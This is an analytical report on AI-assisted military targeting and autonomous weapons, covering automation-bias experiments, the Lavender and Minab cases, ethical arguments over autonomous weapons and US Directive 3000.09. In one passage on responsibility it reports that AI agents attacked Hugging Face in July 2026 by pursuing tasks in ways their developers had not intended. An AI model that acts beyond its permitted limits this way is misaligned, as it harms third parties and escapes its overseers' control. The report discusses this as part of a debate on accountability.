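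Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI program. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time.

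People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and learn its limits as they gain more knowledge.

These figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they do not measure automation bias directly. The task was also very hard: participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to follow a well-tested program.

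Soldiers may behave differently from the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. According to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), the cadets were less than half as likely to make an automation-bias error and more likely to consider the program's confidence level.

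West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain the result, but the researchers say they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets they invited took part, and none of them was under fire or at the end of a long shift. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

An experiment with Israeli personnel found the opposite problem, a reluctance to follow a program's advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 people on a close copy of a real military targeting program. Its abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of this reluctance, known as algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could cause a lot of collateral damage. The aversion was weaker when the program had features that explained its advice. Explanations would help when the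 advice is good, but a convincing one could also make people accept bad advice. In simulations of decisions about lethal force, the Australian Army Research Centre also found that people may not always take an AI aid's information into account.

Requiring several people to approve a strike doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes an experiment in which flight crews given wrong automated cues followed the wrong course more often than crews with a paper checklist, and talked to each other less before deciding. If one officer's confidence in the software discourages the others from speaking up, three officers may catch few more errors than one.

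These results don't support a general rule that people always defer to machines. Training, the stakes, and the program's design and reliability all seem to matter. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

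Approval rates can look similar whether reviewers are careful or careless. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 40 of the mistakes and approves the rest of the list, or 96 per cent. A careless reviewer catches 10 and approves 99 per cent, letting through four times as many mistakes. An army could test its reviewers by adding deliberate errors to the list and counting how many they catch.

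Even a perfect reviewer can't account for information the software leaves out. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap". In its example, an AI program highlights a single building when aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The commander can weigh that building carefully and never learn that there was a better target, or a reason to send the aircraft home.

### Air-defence crews in 2003 and 1988

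During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three people. Crews were supervising the batteries, but the system mistook the aircraft for enemy missiles. Horowitz and Kahn describe a combination of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The units' established practice of relying on the automatic settings made the outcome more likely.

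The crews' supervision did not prevent the deaths. A supervisor who sees a track labelled "missile", with no other information, can either trust the label or risk letting a real missile through. To use a veto well, the supervisor needs evidence from outside the system, such as a flight plan or a call to another unit, and enough time to get it.

In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake when they shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgment instead. A rule that people should always override the machine when in doubt would therefore also lead to civilian deaths.

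### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported, in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, that Israel's army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although the army knew the program was wrong in about one case in ten.

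The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, states the army's principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. A commander who spends 20 seconds on a target still makes the final decision, so the principle doesn't settle the dispute.

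Kahn and colleagues think the reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. They cite later reporting that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made the most important decision when they set the threshold, before any reviewer saw a name. But they could have accepted both a low threshold and brief checks, so Abraham's account could still be correct. Human Rights Watch says four Israeli digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

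If the reported figures are right, one person could have checked all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. About 3,700 of the names would have been wrong. Confirming that a target was male would have removed women from the list, but not male police officers or aid workers whom the program had mistaken for fighters. The content of the check was a bigger problem than its length, because confirming someone's sex doesn't establish whether he is a combatant, however long it takes.

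### How many seconds for each target?

At a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said that in many cases the person making the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software. She also doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation quickly enough to prevent harm, and said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

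If *N* reviewers each work *H* hours a day and the software recommends *R* targets a day, each target gets an average of 3,600*NH*/*R* seconds of review. The campaign against Iran gives some idea of realistic rates. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, or about 433 a day. Maven can reportedly process 5,000 targets a day.

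| Targets a day | Time per target for one reviewer in an eight-hour shift | Time per target with one reviewer on duty around the clock | Eight-hour reviewers needed to spend ten minutes on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 288 seconds | 864 seconds | 3 |
| 433 | 67 seconds | 200 seconds | 10 |
| 1,000 | 29 seconds | 86 seconds | 21 |
| 5,000 | 6 seconds | 17 seconds | 105 |

These are not estimates of how long anyone spent on a target in Iran. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the targets, and reviewers could check many of them before the war began. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time to review each case was "exceedingly small".

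The last column suggests that armies could check targets much more carefully. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the army assigned 105 of those people to review targets, they could spend ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets a day. The army would still have to train them and give them information from outside the program, but the shortage of time results partly from staffing decisions.

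The precautions that the law requires depend partly on the time available, but Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a faster method should not be able to use the resulting time pressure as an excuse for skipping checks. This argument seems right for a planned campaign, where the attacker sets the pace, but less persuasive when a military has to respond to an incoming missile.

Even good checks on individual targets do not limit the total harm. AI targeting programs increase the scale and speed at which armies can find and attack lawful targets (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). If each of 100 lawful strikes is likely to kill one civilian, a reviewer may reasonably approve them all. With 5,000 such strikes, 5,000 civilians may die without any reviewer having made a mistake, so somebody also has to decide how many strikes the war needs.

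### AI's part in the Minab strike

The missile that hit the school in Minab was part of the first day's bombardment of Iran. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry by late November, so the public knows its findings mainly from officials who spoke to journalists. Counts of the dead range from O'Connor's 156 to the 182 that Egypt Independent attributes to Iranian state media.

The officials largely agree that the error began with outdated records. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American databases still listed the site as military. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation which found that satellite images had shown new walls, separate entrances and a playground years earlier. Some analysts noticed, but nobody entered the change in the main targeting database.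 The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military's systems did not exchange the information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by March a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault.

AI's part in the strike is less clear. According to the Arms Control Association, senior US officials said Maven identified priority targets and helped choose weapons during the campaign, but that doesn't establish what it did with this target. In March, former officials and other sources blamed people in interviews for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They thought the compound had probably come from a list the military had built over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. An internal report also said the technology had not caused the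 misidentification, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*.

AI had a larger role in later accounts. Chennamkulath writes that officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg the inquiry had also identified compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI among the failures. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays another Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. These accounts could all be true if Maven recommended the site because of the outdated record and someone approved it without checking further.

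Critics argue that the software made the old error more dangerous. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence, but turned it into a strike at unprecedented speed, with fewer chances to check it. The reported finding on compressed timelines makes this plausible, but no published evidence shows that a slower review would have saved the school. More time would not have helped a reviewer who consulted only the database, because the entry itself was wrong. But Albergotti notes that an internet search could have revealed the school, and a reviewer with more time would have been more likely to do one.

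UN-backed investigators found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The finding concerns US conduct and does not establish how much US software contributed.

The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The AI could help if it compares old records with new images and public sources. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for AI features that protect civilians, and so do not get them.

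### When delay costs lives

Armed forces reply that slow decisions also kill people. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI helped American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". If a rocket launcher is about to fire at a town, a ten-minute review may protect a family near the launcher but leave a family in the town exposed to the rockets.

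Suppose software finds 100 suspected launchers, but five are civilian lorries, and striking each lorry would kill four people. A ten-minute review would catch four of the five mistakes and save 16 lives. During the review, however, 20 of the real launchers would fire. If each killed one person on average, the delay would lead to 20 deaths, or 10 if air defences stopped half the attacks. The law doesn't allow a commander to decide simply by comparing these totals, but urgency affects which checks are feasible.

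This argument applies mainly to targets that are moving or about to attack, and is much weaker for buildings. The compound in Minab had been in American databases for years, and officers planning a surprise attack can check fixed targets in the weeks beforehand without slowing the attack. Speed may also bring less military benefit than commanders expect. By July, according to O'Connor, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that American forces had mostly run out of designated targets in Iran, yet the war continued.

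Jamming is a harder problem, because extra reviewers can't help if the drone can't send them a picture. Hepworth and colleagues are right that control through continuous supervision isn't possible then. Unless the drone aborts when it loses its link, the launch is the last decision anyone makes. A commander who isn't confident that the road will stay free of civilians for the whole mission can still decide not to launch the drone.

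## Would it be wrong to let a machine kill even if it made fewer mistakes?

It could be, if it matters who or what decides that a person should die, as well as how often the decision is mistaken. The Red Cross sorts objections to autonomous weapons along these lines, as The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) explains. Some objections concern the technology's limits, such as software that mistakes a tractor for a tank, and engineers might one day resolve them. Others would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. A few would get stronger as the weapons improved, because a government has more reason to start a war if its weapons work.

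### Would a machine behave better than a soldier?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who developed the ethical governor, sets out the humanitarian case for autonomous weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. In outline, it runs:

1. Fear, anger and exhaustion lead soldiers to commit war crimes.
2. A machine has none of these feelings.
3. A machine does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.
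4. Machines could therefore obey the law of war better than soldiers do, and kill fewer civilians.

Arkin's main evidence for the first premise is a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10 per cent admitted hitting or kicking civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

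But feelings explain only some war crimes. Arkin's lists of causes include unclear orders, pressure to produce a high body count, and the belief that killing civilians helps to win the war. He writes that such thinking is alien to AI, but a commander who thinks that way can still choose the target profile, and the machine will not refuse. Anger also doesn't explain the outdated record behind the Minab school strike.

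The second premise is true of today's weapons, but feelings also hold soldiers back. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, warned in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines built to meet the minimum standard would lack people's capacity to rise above it. Arkin cites a study of the Second World War in which only 15 per cent of 400 American soldiers had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since disputed the figure. If the reluctance was real, it saved some lives, though Arkin counts it among soldiers' failings.

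The third premise works best for a cheap ground robot, which has no fear and so could approach an unknown person and shoot only if he shot first. But this restraint is not guaranteed, because an army that loses too many robots this way, or lets too many targets escape, can change the settings.

Even if all three premises hold, a frightened soldier on the spot is the wrong comparison for an autonomous weapon. The philosopher of technology Asaro (2012) points out in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that a remote pilot is out of danger too, and that if software could tell civilians from combatants better than people can, it could advise the pilot instead of replacing him. Bo (2025) also rejects comparing humans with machines in *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, because errors are likely to come from a series of linked mistakes by both.

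Suppose that in 1,000 attacks, soldiers on the spot would kill 20 civilians by mistake and an autonomous drone would kill 10. If pilots advised by the drone's software killed eight, an army could keep human judgment without killing more civilians. If they killed 12 because they sometimes overrode good advice, keeping them would mean two more deaths than using the autonomous drone. Either result is consistent with the experiments on how people treat a machine's advice. Where jamming prevents a pilot from controlling the drone, the choice is between the autonomous drone, some other weapon and no attack.

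Arkin shows only that a machine might do better than a soldier. He lists building software that can tell combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems remaining". If somebody solved that problem, his argument would be strong. Some human rights groups have argued that armies should use guided bombs where they have them, and the same reasoning would favour a machine that was more accurate than a soldier.

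### Who answers for the deaths?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has identified the soldiers correctly and kills them for a reason, perhaps to avoid the burden of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow finds nobody who could fairly be tried for the aircraft's attack.

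The programmers deserve blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns and makes its own choices may do things they could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those actions to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish a commander for the choices of a machine that really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders no longer determine what it does. He therefore rejects the comparison between a commander who takes a risk by sending such a weapon into action and an artillery officer who fires a shell that might land in the wrong place.

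Sparrow argues that the machine can't take the blame either, because punishment has to make the offender suffer and nobody can make today's machines suffer. If engineers built one that could suffer, people would have to care about its destruction as they care about a soldier's death, and the army would lose its reason for replacing soldiers. He compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders can't fully control them, but too immature to take the blame.

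Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, because otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin". He concludes that it would be unethical to use autonomous weapons if no one could answer for the deaths they cause. But he accepts that existing autonomous weapons are still like artillery, for which commanders can answer. A drone with a trained image classifier cannot decide to kill prisoners to avoid the expense of guarding them. The size of the gap in responsibility depends on what went wrong, as the case of a drone that kills an excavator driver shows.

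| Why the drone killed the driver | Who deserves the blame |
|---|---|
| The commander knew that the software confused excavators with tanks, and that excavators were working nearby | The commander |
| The maker hid test results that showed the confusion | The maker |
| Everyone took proper care, and a rare error occurred | Perhaps nobody, as when a careful gunner makes the same mistake |
| A machine with goals of its own chose to kill a driver it had correctly identified | Nobody, if Sparrow is right |

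Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that commanders are responsible for what autonomous weapons do, because the limits they set on where, when and what a weapon may attack make it an extension of their will. He compares someone who ignores those limits to a man who controls a gun but misuses it by firing blindly into the air.

Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, so he and Sparrow are mostly discussing different machines. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are more like the machines Sparrow discusses, because they pursued their tasks in ways their developers had not intended. An army that put similar agents in charge of weapons would find Wood's answer much harder to use.

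Several philosophers have tried to close the responsibility gap for less predictable weapons. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing sign a "blank check" and accept responsibility for whatever the machines do. Taddeo and Blanchard would allow a weapon only if someone accepts responsibility for it beforehand. A volunteer has less reason to complain of unfairness, but agreeing to take the blame for a killing doesn't make someone guilty of it. Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, examines Taddeo and Blanchard's proposal and argues that philosophers have neglected how armed forces actually hold people to account and what incentives commanders face. An officer might readily sign if he expected his superiors to protect him.

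In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) would instead divide responsibility among the weapon's makers, its military commanders and their civilian superiors. This matches how armies work, since politicians and generals set many of the limits on what a drone crew may do. But each person's share might then be too small for anyone to face a serious penalty.

Courts can also make a state or a manufacturer pay without finding an individual guilty. Heyns warns in his UN report that victims who sue manufacturers would often have to do so abroad and without the money for it, and he suggests relying more on state responsibility. Compensation would help the excavator driver's family, but it would not tell them who was responsible and why, which Sparrow thinks they deserve to know. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace part of this disagreement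 to a much older one about what it means to hold somebody responsible.

The responsibility gap is a reason to regulate the weapons that armies have now. States could require a named commander for each use, prohibit the weapons from learning in the field, and, as Heyns suggested, require investigators to review recordings of every lethal attack. The gap would justify a ban only on machines whose choices nobody could limit in advance.

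### Does it matter that a machine cannot understand death?

Heyns and Asaro also make an objection that would stand even if the machines were perfectly accurate. Heyns held that a human being must make the decision to kill and bear the weight of it, even if the target is an enemy soldier and even if machines would save lives on average. In a later article, quoted in *Non-conscious on conscious violence* (Haiden, 2025), Heyns wrote that someone must "take the time and apply his or her mind". A machine cannot do this, because it does not understand what it takes from the person it kills.

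Asaro compares the decision to kill to a trial. Defendants have a right to have people consider their case, so he thinks it would be wrong to replace judges with a program, however well it performed. He argues that the law of war likewise gives people a duty to consider each life before they take it, and that they cannot hand this duty to a machine. Hurried human approval would not satisfy him either, since someone who lacks time and information "may be no better than an automaton". The comparison is limited, because a soldier gets no hearing before the enemy shoots him, and the enemy may lawfully shoot knowing only that he is a soldier.

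Artillery shells and landmines don't understand death either, and gunners who shell a wood at night don't consider each man in it. Sparrow argued in a later article that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), published in the same journal, called the supposed difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory.

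Defenders of the dignity argument answer that a person decided to shell the wood and the shell did not choose among the men there, whereas an autonomous weapon sorts people into those it will attack and those it will not. Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that the wrong lies in this process of targeting, not in its physical effect, because the system turns a person into data and cannot weigh his moral worth. They and other defenders can also agree that mines are wrong on the same grounds, which Heyns thought were among the reasons for banning them.

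That answer is only partly convincing. A commander who sends a drone to attack the soldiers in the wood has also decided that they should die. If a shell would kill the medic along with the riflemen, but the drone would recognise and spare him, it is hard to see how using the drone shows him less respect. An officer who approves a name from a list after 20 seconds also reduces a person to data.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* argues that justifying a ban on grounds of dignity requires a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that always violates dignity. Failing to understand death doesn't qualify, because an artillery shell doesn't understand it either. Killing someone whom no person has individually considered doesn't qualify, because shells and mines also do that. Sorting people by their data doesn't qualify either,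 because some human analysts do it and an autonomous gun that shoots only at missiles does not.

Haiden suggests that people are troubled mainly because something without conscious experience kills someone who has it. He imagines a machine that does more to preserve life than a tired soldier would, and finds that nobody has shown why being killed by it must violate dignity. He thinks the answer depends on how people express respect for conscious life, which they have not settled. Critics could still argue that such a killing is disrespectful, since most people think it wrong to desecrate a corpse even though the dead person feels nothing.

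A narrower version of the argument concerns mercy. *Bez prawa do litości* (2020), a Polish review of four dignity arguments, finds that only this one is both valid and distinct from other objections, but does not consider it enough for a worldwide ban. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but seldom requires them to. A soldier who finds a young conscript asleep in a trench may decide to leave him alone. A drone programmed to attack everyone who matches its target profile cannot make that choice. *Autonomous Weapons and the Significance of Choosing Not to Use Force*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, objects that this turns a permission to kill into an instruction. Some chance for mercy is lost, but a commander can still show some before launch by narrowing the profile, and an artillery crew cannot spare the conscript either once it has fired.

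If the dignity argument succeeds, it justifies a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate they become, but gives no reason to ban guns that shoot down missiles. In the earlier example, banning the more accurate weapon would mean two more dead civilians in every 1,000 attacks. Heyns would accept those deaths because he regarded the dignity objection as overriding. The civilians near the target would probably prefer the weapon that was less likely to kill them, and their preference should count for a great deal. This is a good reason not to reject a more accurate weapon on grounds of dignity alone, though no army has yet shown that it has one.

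### Would wars become easier to start?

Autonomous weapons could keep soldiers out of danger and make some attacks more precise. For a country that has to defend itself with conscripts, these are large benefits. But leaders who expect few casualties among their own troops may also be more willing to attack. Heyns argued that where the public would not support a ground invasion, the real alternative to unmanned weapons may be no force at all.

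The total number of deaths could then rise even if each war killed fewer people. If autonomous weapons cut the civilian deaths in a typical war from 1,000 to 500, twice as many wars would cancel the gain. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), studies suggest that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems. The evidence so far is indirect, because no government has had a large autonomous force for long enough to compare its behaviour before and after. Missiles and piloted drones already let governments attack without risking their troops, so autonomy would mainly let them attack on a larger scale with fewer pilots. It would not make a war between equals safe, as the losses in Ukraine show. The temptation to start a war is probably strongest when a powerful state faces a weak one. Heyns added that an enemy who can find no soldiers to attack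 may attack civilians instead.

Better technology would make repression easier. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. Heyns's UN report repeats a remark that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. A weapon that could reliably recognise the leaders of a protest would be more useful to the ruler than one that made mistakes. Rules for the battlefield would not protect protesters in a country that is not at war. Preventing this would take limits on police use and on who may buy the weapons.

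Armed groups are harder to stop, since they can put copied software on cheap airframes and will ignore a treaty. A ban on possession could still leave fewer weapons for them to steal or buy. Asaro notes that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions made both weapons harder to produce at a profit, though they eliminated neither.

Autonomous weapons might also start a fight that nobody ordered. Asaro compares this with 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9 per cent, in the Dow Jones share index. Two countries might patrol a border with drones set to return fire. If one drone's software mistook a flare for a shot, the two sides could be fighting before any officer had looked at the video. Governments could prevent much of this without banning the drones, by requiring a person to authorise the first shot outside an existing war, except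 when defending against incoming missiles.

These dangers justify a wider ban only if governments cannot enforce narrower limits. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) proposes banning weapons that operate without human supervision and allowing some supervised ones under strict conditions. That would prevent many accidents, but a dictator could still use supervised drones. It would also ban an unsupervised drone that attacks only tanks on an empty road, even though that drone may endanger fewer civilians than a supervised one that targets individual fighters in a city. It seems better to decide which weapons to ban based on what they may attack and where.

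## What do national rules demand, and can an AI company refuse military uses?

The United States has one of the most detailed public policies on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Senior officials have to approve many of these weapons twice before troops can use them, but the directive bans none outright. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic sought firmer limits on how the armed forces could use its software. The Pentagon refused and declared the company a risk to national security.

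### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first version, explained the main changes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

Three officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

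Formal development begins only after an early design stage, so engineers can build experimental drones that pick their own targets before any of these officials has approved them. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, which excludes tests and exercises. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth has suggested testing weapons on battlefields, which would blur the distinction between testing and fielding, since a drone being tested there can kill people too.

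Suppose a company proposes a drone that searches a road for tanks. In the first review, the officials check that the design keeps each attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that the plan for using the drone accounts for the risk to anyone who isn't a target. In the second, they check that testers have tried the drone in realistic conditions, including against an enemy's likely countermeasures, and that someone is watching for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail.

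The directive sets no maximum error rate. The 2012 version required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, whereas the current one calls for "sufficient confidence" that they will. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission. The new wording is more realistic, because no number of trials can prove that a drone will never attack a tractor, but it leaves the Pentagon to decide how many such mistakes are acceptable.

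Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. The table applies the exemptions to six examples.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a tank its pilot has marked | No | It is semi-autonomous and has no autonomous mode |
| The same drone with a mode that searches for tanks | Yes | One autonomous mode is enough |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | No | It attacks only objects, in defence of the crew |
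| Supervised gun that defends an uncrewed boat against drones | No | The 2023 revision added this exemption |
| Supervised sentry gun that fires at people | Yes | The exemptions for defence cover only equipment as targets |
| Jammer that finds and disrupts enemy radars by itself | No | It uses no physical force and affects only equipment |

The exemption for uncrewed boats and vehicles may turn out to be the most important. A gun defending a crewed ship is exempt only if it is meant to stop sudden or massed attacks, but Scharre points out that guns defending uncrewed craft don't have to meet this condition. The Pentagon plans to buy many more uncrewed craft. Exempt weapons skip the most senior approvals but still have to pass testing and a legal review.

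### What "appropriate" human judgment means

The directive does not require a person to approve every strike, though many people still believe it does. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) corrects news reports of such a requirement. People must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they need not control it by hand.

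The exemptions may help explain the confusion. If a person selects every target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review. But a weapon can pass that review even if a person doesn't select every target.

A 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service described "appropriate" as a flexible term in the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and argued that no single level suits every weapon. That is a fair point, since the time available to decide ranges from seconds for a sailor facing a salvo of missiles to days for an officer planning an attack on a building.

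Critics want a firmer rule. The advocacy group ARI told the armed services committees in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. The first complaint would be easier to answer if the Pentagon published examples of what it had judged appropriate for particular weapons. Without them, outsiders cannot show that a weapon falls short of the standard.

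### Waivers and what Congress learns about them

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 wording suggested that the three reviewing officials had to request a waiver together. Under the 2023 version, any one of them can request it, which Scharre calls a subtle change. The waiver clause covers the review and its criteria but does not mention the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review, so those presumably still apply.

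Nobody outside the government knows how strict the review is in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. This could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or that the Pentagon had waived the review for any that did, according to Breaking Defense (2023). When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch.

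Congress has since demanded more information. Under a 2023 law, the secretary of defense must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. A later law requires a yearly report until 2029 listing every lethal autonomous weapon that officials have approved under the directive and every one whose review they have waived, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* also requires that the committees be told of each waiver within 30 days, including its reason and duration. These rules let a few members of Congress find out what the Pentagon has approved, but give them no power to block it.

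The directive does not appear to have changed in 2026. In March, the Congressional Research Service still listed January 2023 as the latest revision, and in July Tan argued that the directive's definitions needed an update.

### The rules Congress drafted in June 2026

*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported on 8 June that the president was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Two days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

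Most of the committee's rules come from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, trace that provision to Senator Mark Kelly.

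The draft explains what human judgment requires in more detail than the directive does:

- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its attack.
- The weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and must give its controllers adequate data.
- It must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The Pentagon must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place.

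The records could matter most to the victims of an attack, since wreckage rarely shows whether a pilot or the software chose the target. But a loitering munition would have to transmit its records before it exploded, and jamming might prevent that. A central record of near misses would also help the Pentagon notice when drones in different units were making the same mistake.

The rule on supervision is harder to apply to the drones that armies most want. An American version of the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia, which had no link to an operator, would seem to break the Senate's rule. The case is less clear for a drone whose radio the enemy is jamming. The rule would permit it if the weapon only has to accept supervision when the link works, but if someone must be able to stop every attack, the rule would forbid much of what the Pentagon hopes to buy.

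Under the draft, the Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The Arms Control Association notes that the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, a ban that a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed.

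The Senate's rules on weapons would not cover software that only recommends targets, because such software is outside Directive 3000.09. The House draft addresses this gap. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would require guidelines for AI that influences decisions to use force, including systems that develop targets or recommend attacks. After the strike on the school in Minab, targeting software is probably the more urgent subject, although guidelines that the Pentagon writes for itself would be weaker than a law.

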